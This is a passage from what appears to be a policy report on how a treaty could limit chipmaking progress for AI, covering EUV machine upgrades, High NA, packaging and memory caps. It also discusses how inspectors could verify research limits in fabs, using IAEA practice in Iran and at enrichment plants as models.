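| NXE:3800E, full specification | 220 | 0.96 |
| NXE:3800E, early 2026 | 230 | 1.00 |
| NXE:3800F, around 2028 | 260 | 1.13 |
| With a 1,000-watt source, 2031 | 330 | 1.43 |
| Long-term projection | 400–500 | 1.7–2.2 |

The NXE:3800E's throughput has risen 18 percent since its first deliveries, without a new model. The 1,000-watt light source would raise it another 43 percent from today's level. According to heise's *EUV Lithography*, that source replaces one of 600 watts, which is a two-thirds increase in power. Throughput rises by less because the machine also spends time moving and measuring wafers, and brighter light doesn't shorten that time.

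A fab's monthly output, if its EUV machines are the bottleneck, is

wafers a month = machines × wafers an hour × hours in use / EUV exposures per wafer.

Suppose an EUV machine works 80 percent of the time, or 584 hours a month, and each finished wafer needs 20 EUV exposures. One machine then supports about 6,700 finished wafers a month at 230 wafers an hour, and about 9,600 at 330. At a defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre, the extra 2,900 wafers would hold about 82,000 working H100-sized dies, all on a node that the freeze permits. This increase would more than make up for losing one node like A14, which makes a chip of the same size and power about 1.3 times better.

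That calculation is generous, because ASML rates its machines at a light dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre and fine patterns often need more. A fab would also have to buy more etching and deposition machines to keep up. But a company short of EUV machines would gain quickly. ASML (2026) expects to ship about 65 machines with a numerical aperture of 0.33 this year, and raising their output from 220 to 230 wafers an hour would add as much capacity as about three more machines.

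### Where a limit on upgrades could act

Iran built its own centrifuges, whereas chipmakers get EUV machines and most upgrades from ASML. A limit could therefore apply to one supplier instead of every fab. ASML's engineers normally have to install physical upgrades, such as a stronger light source or a better wafer stage, but other upgrades need almost no hardware. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July that much of the upgrade business was now "software led" and took little machine time (ASML, 2026). Service and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion in the second quarter, about 30 percent of the company's revenue.

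Customs officers could watch for large parts, but they would miss a file sent over a network. A limit on software upgrades would have to apply inside ASML, when the company approves an upgrade for a particular machine. ASML would need a list of permitted versions for each machine, and inspectors would need to see which version was running.

Repairs would be harder to handle, because an EUV machine would soon stop working without new parts. A limit therefore has to let ASML replace what breaks without letting it improve the machine. Under the Iran deal, the IAEA had to confirm that a centrifuge had failed before Iran removed it, and Iran had to replace a broken IR-1 with another IR-1. The same rule might not work for EUV machines, because ASML may no longer make the part that failed, and the current version may be better. ASML could perhaps fit the newer part and limit its performance in software,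 if inspectors could check the setting.

Chipmakers can also raise throughput without ASML's help, in ways that a ban on machine upgrades would not cover. If a fab found a light-sensitive coating that needed 20 millijoules per square centimetre instead of 30, each exposure would take less time on the same machine.

Inspectors could instead measure each machine's output, as the IAEA would have done with the IR-2m and the IR-4. They could run wafers at a fixed dose for three hours and count them, so a machine that prints 230 wafers an hour would print 690. Governments could then cap the combined rate for a whole fab. If a fab with 20 such machines were capped at its current 4,600 wafers an hour, it could run only 13 of them after an upgrade to 330 wafers an hour each. But a test at a fixed dose would also fail to detect the speed gained from a better coating. Counting the wafers that leave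 the fab would be simpler and would include every kind of speed-up.

Throughput upgrades let EUV machines make more of the same chips, so a production cap deals with them well enough, and staged tests would add little. If governments froze nodes without capping production, though, these upgrades would undo part of the freeze.

High NA suits a staged limit better. ASML said in September that ten of the machines were running at four customers and that it was installing three more, according to 凤凰网's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026). Inspectors can easily count ten machines, and nobody could hide one in an ordinary laboratory. The machines are also still being improved. The newest model prints 135 wafers an hour and the machines are available 84 percent of the time, so average output is about 113 wafers an hour. ASML aims for more than 180 wafers an hour and 93 percent availability,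 which would raise the average to at least 167. Governments could let each company keep two High NA machines for development and delay their use in production. Since Intel already sells chips printed on one, the rule would start late, as the limits on the IR-2m and the IR-4 did.

Lithography also has long gaps between stages of development. ASML demonstrated the 1,000-watt source in February 2026 and expects it to reach full throughput in a product in 2031. A rule that allowed laboratory demonstrations but blocked shipment would have about five years to take effect.

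### Servicing rules in late 2026

Existing rules restrict which countries may have EUV machines, but no government limits how good the machines may become. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and that the Netherlands has restricted exports of some older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines since 2023. American companies face tighter limits on servicing than their foreign competitors do. Senator Kim's office complains that companies in allied countries can still provide Chinese chipmakers with equipment and servicing that US companies may not.

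Andy Kim is a sponsor of the MATCH Act, a bill that would close this gap. It would bar companies from selling or servicing equipment in China that the country cannot make itself, including the most capable DUV machines, and it would cut off every facility of five Chinese chip companies. US allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would apply American controls to their companies' equipment. Both houses received versions in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its version on 22 April, as AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records. The bill could also cover spare parts and maintenance for machines ASML has already delivered, and its supporters planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

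The bill was still a proposal in early December. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner also objected, as the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reported in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). ASML expects to make about a fifth of its 2026 sales in China. Dassen argues that the limits would push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster.

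The dispute matters because a research limit would depend on the Dutch government, which objects to Washington setting rules for a Dutch company even when the target is China. A limit on upgrades for TSMC, Intel and Samsung would cost ASML much more than one aimed at China, since those companies and the memory makers are its main EUV customers. However, the Dutch government's main complaint about the MATCH Act is that the United States would impose it, whereas the Netherlands would be a party to an international agreement.

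### How packaging gets more from an old node

In practice, a die can be no larger than the area a lithography machine can print at once. Once a die fills that area, its designers can add transistors only by moving to a denser process or by adding another die. Dies designed to work together in one package are called chiplets.

Chiplets usually sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose wiring connects them to each other and to the memory. The memory comes in stacks of eight, twelve or more dies, with vertical wires through the silicon. Fabs can also stack one computing die on another. Solder bumps can join the two dies, but hybrid bonding, which presses their copper pads directly together, allows far more connections. Bumps 40 micrometres apart give 625 connections per square millimetre (1 / 0.04²), while a spacing of 9 micrometres, which TSMC has used for hybrid bonding, gives about 12,300.

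All three accelerators in the table have computing dies from TSMC's 5 nm family. The figures are the manufacturers' own.

| | Nvidia H100 | AMD MI300X | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Computing dies | 1 large | 8 small | 2 large |
| Memory stacks | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 192 | 288 |
| Memory speed, terabytes a second | 3.35 | 5.3 | 8 |
| 16-bit operations a second, trillions | about 990 | about 1,300 | about 2,250 |

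AMD used hybrid bonding to attach its eight computing dies to four larger dies underneath, which handle communication and come from an older process.

Adding computing dies speeds up a language model much more if memory is added too. For a model that spends 64 percent of its time on arithmetic, 26 percent on memory and 10 percent on delays, the *Defying Moore* formula gives a speed increase of 1 / (0.32 + 0.26 + 0.10) = 1.47 times from doubling the computing dies alone. Doubling the memory speed as well raises this to 1 / (0.32 + 0.13 + 0.10) = 1.82 times. Both figures assume that the dies share the work perfectly.

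Small dies also waste less silicon. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 20 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies work, compared with 67 percent of 200-square-millimetre dies. A fab that tested small dies and joined only the good ones would get more than three times as much working silicon from each wafer. Assembly reduces this gain. If each part has a 99 percent chance of surviving assembly, a package of ten parts works 90 percent of the time and one of twenty works 82 percent of the time, and a failure can ruin every other part in the package.

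Packages are getting larger. ASML shipped its first lithography machine for packaging in 2025 (ASML, 2025). The machine can print interposers of up to 3,432 square millimetres without stitching, four times the area of the largest die, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML launches revolutionary lithography scanner for advanced 3D packaging*. That year, TSMC announced plans for interposers in 2027 with 9.5 times the area of the largest die and room for at least twelve memory stacks.

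### What a staged packaging limit would count

A packaging limit could restrict four things, and inspectors could measure all of them.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing dies per package | X-ray image | Use larger dies |
| Distance between bonds | Cut through a sample and use a microscope | Join dies side by side instead of stacking them |
| Memory stacks per package | X-ray image, checked against memory makers' sales | Taller or faster stacks |
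| Trial packages a month | Count packages and the parts that went into them | Test with dies that cannot compute |

Limiting the number of dies in a package would be a weak restriction. The American company Cerebras makes a single-piece processor of about 46,000 square millimetres, most of a whole wafer, on TSMC's 5 nm process, and a rule of "no more than two dies" would permit it. The total area of computing silicon in a package or the total number of transistors would be a better measure. US export rules already count transistors across all the dies in a package.

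A limit on bond distance would affect many products that have little to do with AI, such as phone camera sensors and some of AMD's desktop processors, which use hybrid bonding. The rule could apply only to packages with more than a certain area of computing silicon, but engineers could still perfect the bonding method on permitted products. Exempting phone chips from a limit on a new logic process has the same weakness.

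High-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used in AI chips, is the most promising thing to limit. Three companies make nearly all of it, and a cap would restrict AI chips directly while barely affecting phones, since few civilian products outside data centres use it. Negotiators should cap total gigabytes and bandwidth rather than the number of stacks, because a stack of 16 dies holds a third more than a stack of 12.

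Limits on trial volumes would work less well, because packaging engineers can learn much from dies that don't compute. They can fill a package with dummy dies that carry only wiring or heaters, then check whether the bonds hold, whether the package warps and how well it sheds heat. The counterpart in the Iran deal is mechanical testing of centrifuges. Dummy dies would let companies test easily without accumulating AI accelerators, but would also let them finish most of the development during the permitted stages.

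Packages with working dies would quickly reach other limits. The draft treaty's limit outside monitored buildings is the equivalent of 16 H100s, or about seven B300s, but five B300s would already exceed its memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. A staged rule could therefore allow any number of dummy packages and about four working ones, and keep additional working packages in monitored buildings until volume production was allowed.

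### Which limit fits better

A staged limit suits High NA better than it suits packaging. High NA machines are few and easy to count, one company makes them, and years pass between a demonstration and a product. Packaging, by contrast, uses older kinds of equipment, such as ASML's packaging machine, which prints with 365-nanometre light and competes with Canon's. Each new package mostly enlarges or combines methods that already work, so there is no obvious stage at which to stop development. TSMC's dominance of the most advanced packaging would help inspectors, but other companies already do similar work on a smaller scale.

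The choice of what to restrict depends on how much a technology matters to AI as well as how easy it is to control. Delaying High NA EUV machines would do little to limit AI, because fabs could print the same layers with more exposures on their existing machines. Packaging matters more to AI accelerators, and the best way to restrict it is probably a permanent cap on the memory and computing silicon in each finished package, rather than staged limits.

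Limiting transistors alone would almost certainly shift effort into packaging, because companies already turn to it when they stay on an old node. Nvidia chose to do this with the B300, while Huawei had less choice because export controls keep it from using TSMC's newest processes. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which it began selling widely in 2025, joins two computing dies in one package. On paper, it reaches about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about four fifths of the H100's figure. Demand for older nodes is also strong, and ASML reported in July 2026 that chipmakers were adding capacity at 5 and 4 nm, as well as at 3 nm, to supply AI products.

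Packaging would replace only part of what a new node offers. A company held at N2 could match the speed of a chip made three nodes later by joining slightly more than two dies, but the extra dies would still take wafers and electricity. Shorter connections between the dies would save some of that electricity, but not most of it. Secret data centres would therefore remain about as hard to hide as they are now. Total AI computing would depend on how many wafers the fabs could print, and faster EUV machines would raise that number every few years.

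## Checking a research limit inside a chip factory

Governments would accept a cap on test wafers only if they could check that others were keeping to it, and the checks would have to happen inside factories whose owners keep almost every detail of their processes secret. IAEA inspectors did similar work in Iran, where they had to confirm that engineers were testing only the permitted types and numbers of centrifuges. In the early 1980s, the agency had also helped work out how inspectors could enter a commercial centrifuge plant without learning how the centrifuges worked.

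### What inspectors could check in Iran

The limits on testing lasted ten years, but most of the inspectors' rights lasted longer. Paragraph 71 of the EEAS text gave inspectors regular access to the Natanz enrichment site for 15 years, including every part of the pilot plant, with daily access on request. Paragraph 67 committed Iran to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors within nine months, and to give them long-term visas and working space at nuclear sites.

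Instruments monitored activity between visits. Paragraph 67 let the IAEA fit electronic seals that report their status to inspectors on the site and would show if someone opened a sealed valve or cabinet. It also allowed on-line enrichment measurement, which measures the share of uranium-235 in the gas as it flows through a pipe.

Paragraphs 79 and 80 extended the checks to the workshops for 20 years. Iran had to list all its rotor tubes and bellows and report any change. Inspectors could count and number all of them, including those inside finished centrifuges. Iran also had to declare the machines that make these parts, and the IAEA could monitor them continuously. These included flow-forming machines, which stretch metal into thin tubes, and filament-winding machines, which wind carbon fibre around a core.

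Inspectors can count rotor tubes to work out the maximum number of centrifuges. The IR-1's rotor assembly is about 180 cm long and its aluminium tubes are 40 cm each, according to Voûte and Lincy, so one machine takes four. An IR-8 also takes four. If 40 IR-8 tubes were missing from the inventory, inspectors would know that up to ten machines could be running somewhere they had not seen.

Under paragraph 52, the IAEA would confirm each year that the "nature and scope and scale" of Iran's enrichment and research matched its long-term plan. Inspectors can check scale by counting, but they have to use judgement to assess nature and scope. Even the counting was contentious, because the plan allowed "roughly 10" machines.

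Paragraphs 75 to 78 of the deal set a timetable for cases where the IAEA suspected secret work at a site Iran had not declared. Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on access or some alternative. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise, by consensus or by a vote of at least five of its eight members. Iran then had three days to comply, so the whole process could take 24 days.

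Under paragraph 74, inspectors had to keep their requests to the minimum necessary. The IAEA had to take "every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets". A protocol between Britain and the IAEA, published by the UK government (2024), contains almost the same words, so Iran was not given special treatment. The leak of Iran's confidential research plan showed that the protection was imperfect.

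Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that most of these were standard IAEA methods, which the deal applied more often or at more kinds of site. The one new mechanism was a monitored purchasing channel, through which Iran had to get approval to import a wide range of nuclear-related goods.

### Entering a plant without learning its design

Iran's centrifuges had little commercial value, but the owners of Western enrichment plants had competitors. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands developed centrifuges together and built a plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a conversation recorded for the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former IAEA negotiator recalls that inspectors were not allowed inside. From outside, they could not give assurance that nobody was diverting uranium or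 enriching it further than declared. According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker 2017), such disputes had delayed a standard inspection method for more than a decade.

In November 1980, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands joined the United States, Japan and Australia in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, together with inspectors from the IAEA and from Euratom, the European nuclear agency. The project took two and a half years (Menzel, 1984, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*). The European partners struggled to agree even among themselves. Walker found that by late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch government would make its own deal with the inspectors for the Almelo plant.

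In an American contribution to the project, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. They judged 84 feasible and narrowed these to ten candidate strategies. One idea was to keep inspectors out of the sensitive areas and have plant staff carry sealed radiation detectors for them. The inspectors would then have needed a way to confirm, from outside, where each detector was and whether the staff were using it properly. Gordon and colleagues thought this option was the hardest technically and might not be feasible.

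In February 1983 the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access", which lets inspectors enter the cascade hall without warning, but only a limited number of times. They look for new pipework, extra valves and places where someone could feed in or draw off uranium. They also hold a radiation detector against a pipe to check whether the gas inside is below 20 percent uranium-235. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, this is a "go/no-go" test, so the inspectors get a yes or a no and learn little about how well the centrifuges perform. The same rules were to apply to every country with the technology, so no company had to reveal more than its rivals.

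Plant designers can make these visits easier. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) recommends fixed inspection routes from which inspectors can see the pipes but not the secret equipment. Operators may put up curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors away from a spot would not be enough. Sensitive drawings can stay at the plant in storage that both the IAEA and the government seal.

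The same guide describes weaknesses in the 1983 approach. Some plants could convert low-enriched uranium to weapon-usable material faster than the project had assumed. Since 1996, inspectors have taken environmental samples inside cascade halls to look for traces of uranium enriched beyond the declared level. Some plants also use a "mailbox", a file whose entries the operator cannot later change. The operator records each newly filled cylinder of uranium there, usually within a day, and keeps the cylinder for an agreed time in case the inspectors choose to check it.

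The Hexapartite governments had an easier task than checking a limit on research. They needed to know what the centrifuges produced and could leave the quality of the machines secret. A research limit restricts that quality, so inspectors have to measure at least part of what the owner wants to hide. In Iran, inspectors needed an agreed description of each centrifuge model before they could tell which one was running. The go/no-go test could still work for chips if a laboratory measured a process in full but reported only whether it was within the limit.

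### Six kinds of evidence in a fab

Chipmaking leaves records at several points, and they differ in how much they establish and how much they give away.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Secrets it exposes | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | How many wafers entered the fab | Output, and yield if compared with sales | Resident inspectors |
| Mask sets | Which designs the fab can print, and how fine each pattern is | Customers' circuits | Mask makers or resident inspectors |
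| Lithography logs | How many exposures the fab made, with which masks | Order of steps, exposure settings | The fab, with ASML confirming the records |
| Process design kit releases | That designers can start work on a process | Targets for speed, power and density | Design-software companies and customers |
| Microscope cross-sections of sampled chips | Pitches, transistor type, position of power lines | Structure and materials | An independent laboratory |
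| Teardown of chips on sale | The same features in a finished product | Nothing a competitor could not learn by buying one | Any well-equipped laboratory |

Wafer starts are the easiest quantity to count. A cap of 100 wafers a month would allow four full carriers, and in a building used only for development, an inspector could check the total in minutes. But the inspector could not tell from a count which process the wafers go through. In a production fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month, or 400 carriers, four carriers of wafers for an unapproved process would look like all the others.

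The IAEA's mailbox suggests a remedy. As each lot of wafers started, the fab would record its process and masks in a file it could not alter, and it would set aside one wafer from each finished lot for a few weeks. Inspectors would pick lots at random and send the wafers to a laboratory. If 4 lots in 400 were on an unapproved process and inspectors examined 20, their chance of finding at least one would be

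1 − (380 × 379 × 378 × 377) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 19 percent.

Over a year of monthly checks, the chance rises to about 92 percent, and the fab loses only 0.2 percent of its wafers. At commercial enrichment plants, the IAEA aims to verify at least 20 percent of the uranium flow. If inspectors examined the same share of lots, 80 out of 400, they would have a 59 percent chance of finding the programme in any one month. These figures assume that every lot is in the file and that the laboratory always recognises the process. Inspectors would need an independent count of the wafers to make sure that no lot is missing.

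Baker proposes several ways to get such a count. Inspectors could put instruments on chipmaking machines or their power supplies, track the fab's purchases of materials, and permanently monitor what leaves the site. Baker wants to account for finished AI chips, so these methods measure how much a fab makes rather than how advanced its process is. Examining the insides of the machines might reveal more, but Baker expects it would be harder, would interrupt production more, and could raise stronger objections about secrecy.

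Inspectors could check the wafer count against lithography logs. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month makes about 200,000 exposures, and another 100 wafers would add only 1 percent. Fabs strip and reprint some wafers when a pattern comes out badly, so a 1 percent difference would not prove that a fab had run extra wafers. On a development line allowed 100 wafers a month, another 100 would double the number of exposures. An agreement would therefore be much easier to check if it confined new processes to declared development lines, as the Iran deal confined tests with uranium to the pilot plant. Chipmakers would dislike this, because they often develop a process on machines that also make products.

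A lithography machine's full logs are among a fab's most sensitive records, since the exposure settings for each layer are part of the recipe. Inspectors would need only the number of exposures made with each mask. ASML could confirm that the machine's software reports those totals correctly. Its engineers already service the machines, so involving ASML would reveal less than involving an outsider.

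Masks are the nearest equivalent of rotor tubes. They are hard to make, each can be numbered, and inspectors could watch the machines that write them. Most EUV machines shrink the mask's pattern fourfold, so lines 24 nanometres apart on the chip are 96 nanometres apart on the mask. An inspector could therefore measure how fine a process is before the fab prints its first wafer. If the fab splits a layer between two masks, each mask has a coarser pattern than the finished layer, so the inspector has to know which masks belong together.

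Counting masks would not limit production, though, because a single mask can print thousands of wafers, while a rotor tube goes into only one centrifuge. Masks also carry customers' circuits, which a foundry has promised to keep confidential. Inspectors could instead measure the small test patterns that fabs usually print in the strips between dies, if they had some assurance that the dies used the same dimensions.

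A process design kit leaves records outside the chipmaker. Scher suggests that inspectors work with the design-software companies Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, whose tools use the kits. If a foundry released a kit for an unapproved process, its customers and their software suppliers would know. The check is weaker for Intel and Samsung, which design their own chips and could pass an early kit between departments.

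Cross-sections are the strongest evidence of which process a fab is running. If a fab used up a 5 percent tolerance on density by shrinking the cells equally in both directions, each dimension would fall by about 2.4 percent, so a gate pitch of 48 nanometres would become 46.8. That 1.2-nanometre difference is hard to measure on one transistor, but over a row of 100 it adds up to nearly 120 nanometres, which an electron microscope would show clearly. The laboratory could then report a yes or no.

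Inspectors using only a microscope would miss some improvements. Engineers can make transistors faster or less leaky by changing a material or a heat treatment, without changing any dimension much. A small upgrade such as TSMC's step from N2P to N2U might hardly show in cross-section. Inspectors would have to test transistors electrically to catch it, and the results would reveal the performance figures that competitors most want.

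Scher also suggests taking apart chips that are on sale, which would reveal no new secrets because competitors already do it. But analysts would have to wait until a chip reached the market. They could examine Samsung's SF2 process, for example, only after a phone that used it went on sale, long after the first test wafers. They would also miss any accelerator that its maker used only in its own data centres.

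### Who the inspectors would be

A resident inspector in a fab would gradually learn a great deal, even with rules about curtains and routes. Scher still recommends full-time auditors for organisations likely to do restricted research, and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But those inspectors work for the plant's own government, and TSMC would find it much harder to accept an inspector from a country that supports one of its competitors.

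Software could take over some of the reading. Scher proposes that an AI system review all of an AI company's code and tell inspectors only whether it found restricted research. A similar system could go through a fab's wafer records and exposure logs without showing them to anyone. Scher notes that inspectors have to be sure that the review covers everything it should, and that nobody has tricked the AI or given it a task it does badly. Both difficulties would apply to fabs as well.

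Companies could also register their research plans in advance, much as Iran submitted its plan to the IAEA. Scher expects that registration would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also leave a deliberate violator with fewer excuses, because avoiding registration would be a clear breach. For chips, inspectors would probably have to check the work against the plan more than once a year. Engineers on a line that ran 100 wafers a month would have drawn their conclusions long before an annual review.

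Employees are another source of evidence, since a new process needs a large team and any member could report a violation. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which offers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect whistleblowers and interviews to work well, including for checking claims about chip production. Both methods reveal few of the chipmaker's trade secrets, since an informant only has to say that a project exists.

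Scher and Thiergart discuss fabs mainly as a place to start counting AI chips. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because so few companies make the chips. They also argue that physical access can often replace verification technology that is not ready yet. That would help governments that want to act quickly, but more access to a fab also exposes more of its secrets.

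Verifying that a fab has stopped is easier than verifying that it is keeping to a limit. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates the technology for confirming a shutdown as highly ready, since satellite images and electricity use would show whether a fab was running. It rates the readiness of inspections at working fabs as medium, meaning they would still take significant effort to put into practice. Inspectors checking a limit on research would have to identify the process as well as count the chips or check their designs, so those inspections are probably further from ready.

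The record of nuclear inspection is somewhat encouraging. Baker notes that inspectors have verified arms agreements without seeing much of the valuable research behind centrifuges, missiles and bombers, but is unsure whether they could do the same for AI agreements. The arms agreements mostly limited numbers of weapons or uses of material. The more closely a chip agreement tried to define a permitted process, the less that record would reassure the process's owners.

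### Fabs and laboratories that nobody declares

Inspectors at declared fabs would learn nothing about a secret one. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a fab able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complicated to build in secret today, and that this will probably remain true for some years. The danger would grow if dangerous AI came to need less computing power, because simpler chips from a smaller fab would then be enough. Even that fab would be easier to find than the data centre that used its chips. The paper suggests preparing for this by tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

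A secret research line could be smaller than a secret factory because it would not have to mass-produce chips, but it could not be very small if it ran complete wafers on a leading process. Rapidus's pilot line has more than 200 machines, including one for EUV. ASML knows where it has delivered every EUV machine and supplies the parts that keep them running. Its records would serve the same purpose as the monitored purchasing channel for Iran's imports.

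This check would weaken if another country learned to build comparable machines. It is also weaker for processes like SMIC's, which print fine patterns with older lithography machines, because there are many more of those and companies other than ASML also make them.

The IAEA's history shows why governments would want more than inspections of declared sites. Baker found that the agency's older system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. The IAEA has investigated what proved to be secret nuclear facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason it started looking. The fourth country was Iraq, where the agency had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

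Inspectors looking for secret chip research could not use particle sampling, one of the IAEA's best tools. Centrifuge plants release tiny particles of enriched uranium, which inspectors can collect and identify, but Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A fab's chemicals would not reveal which node it was developing, because fabs use much the same chemicals for many processes. Governments would have to rely on satellite images, purchase records and human sources.

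Experience with Russia under arms treaties suggests that violations at the development stage also take time to recognise. Baker recounts that Russia had been developing a banned missile for about five years before the United States publicly accused it of a violation. According to US intelligence, the missile may have been impossible to identify as a violation until late in its testing. An unapproved chip process could be just as hard to identify while it consisted of single transistors and partly processed wafers.

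If inspectors suspected a particular building, the Iran deal's 24-day procedure would probably be fast enough for a full-flow line, since nobody could remove a cleanroom with 200 machines in that time without leaving a trace. But staff in a university laboratory could clear away an experiment in an afternoon.

### Which limits inspectors could check

The table rates each stage of development by how confidently inspectors could check a limit on it. The ratings are rough, because no agreement has ever included such inspections of a chip process.

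| Stage | What others could observe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Publications, software licences | Very low |
| Single transistors and small university experiments | Publications, some purchases | Low |
| Experiments on a few steps in a company fab | Partly processed wafers that resemble ordinary yield work | Low |
| Full-flow wafers on a declared development line | Wafer counts, masks, exposure totals, cross-sections | High |
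| Full-flow wafers inside a production fab | The same records, among thousands of permitted wafers | Moderate |
| Design kits for outside customers | Records at customers and software companies | Fairly high |
| Product trials | Complete mask sets, customers' staff, orders for packaging | High |
| Volume production | Thousands of wafers, chips on sale | Very high |

Inspectors could most confidently check a ban on volume production. A new process is of little commercial use until a fab makes many chips with it, and by then hundreds of people outside the company know about it. Inspectors could also check a cap on full-flow wafers with good confidence if companies ran all such wafers on declared lines. Today they could be fairly sure that no secret line was running full-flow wafers with EUV, as long as ASML cooperated.

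Limits on earlier work would be close to unenforceable. An engineer testing a new insulator on a few wafers might be preparing the next node or improving the yield of the current one, and is often doing both. Universities around the world run similar experiments, and simulations leave even less for inspectors to find. A single experimental transistor is also far easier to hide than a centrifuge. Controls on chips would therefore have to begin at a later stage of development than the Iran deal's, which started at the first physical prototype.

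Even where inspectors could expect to find a violation, they would find it months after it began. In the production fab that ran four unapproved lots a month, the first wafers would take about three months to finish. If inspectors examined 20 lots a month, they would then need more than five months on average to pick an unapproved one, and the company would have started about 800 wafers by then. If they examined 80 lots a month, they would need less than two months, and the company would have started closer to 500. The inspectors could have those wafers destroyed, but the company's engineers would keep the measurements they had already made.
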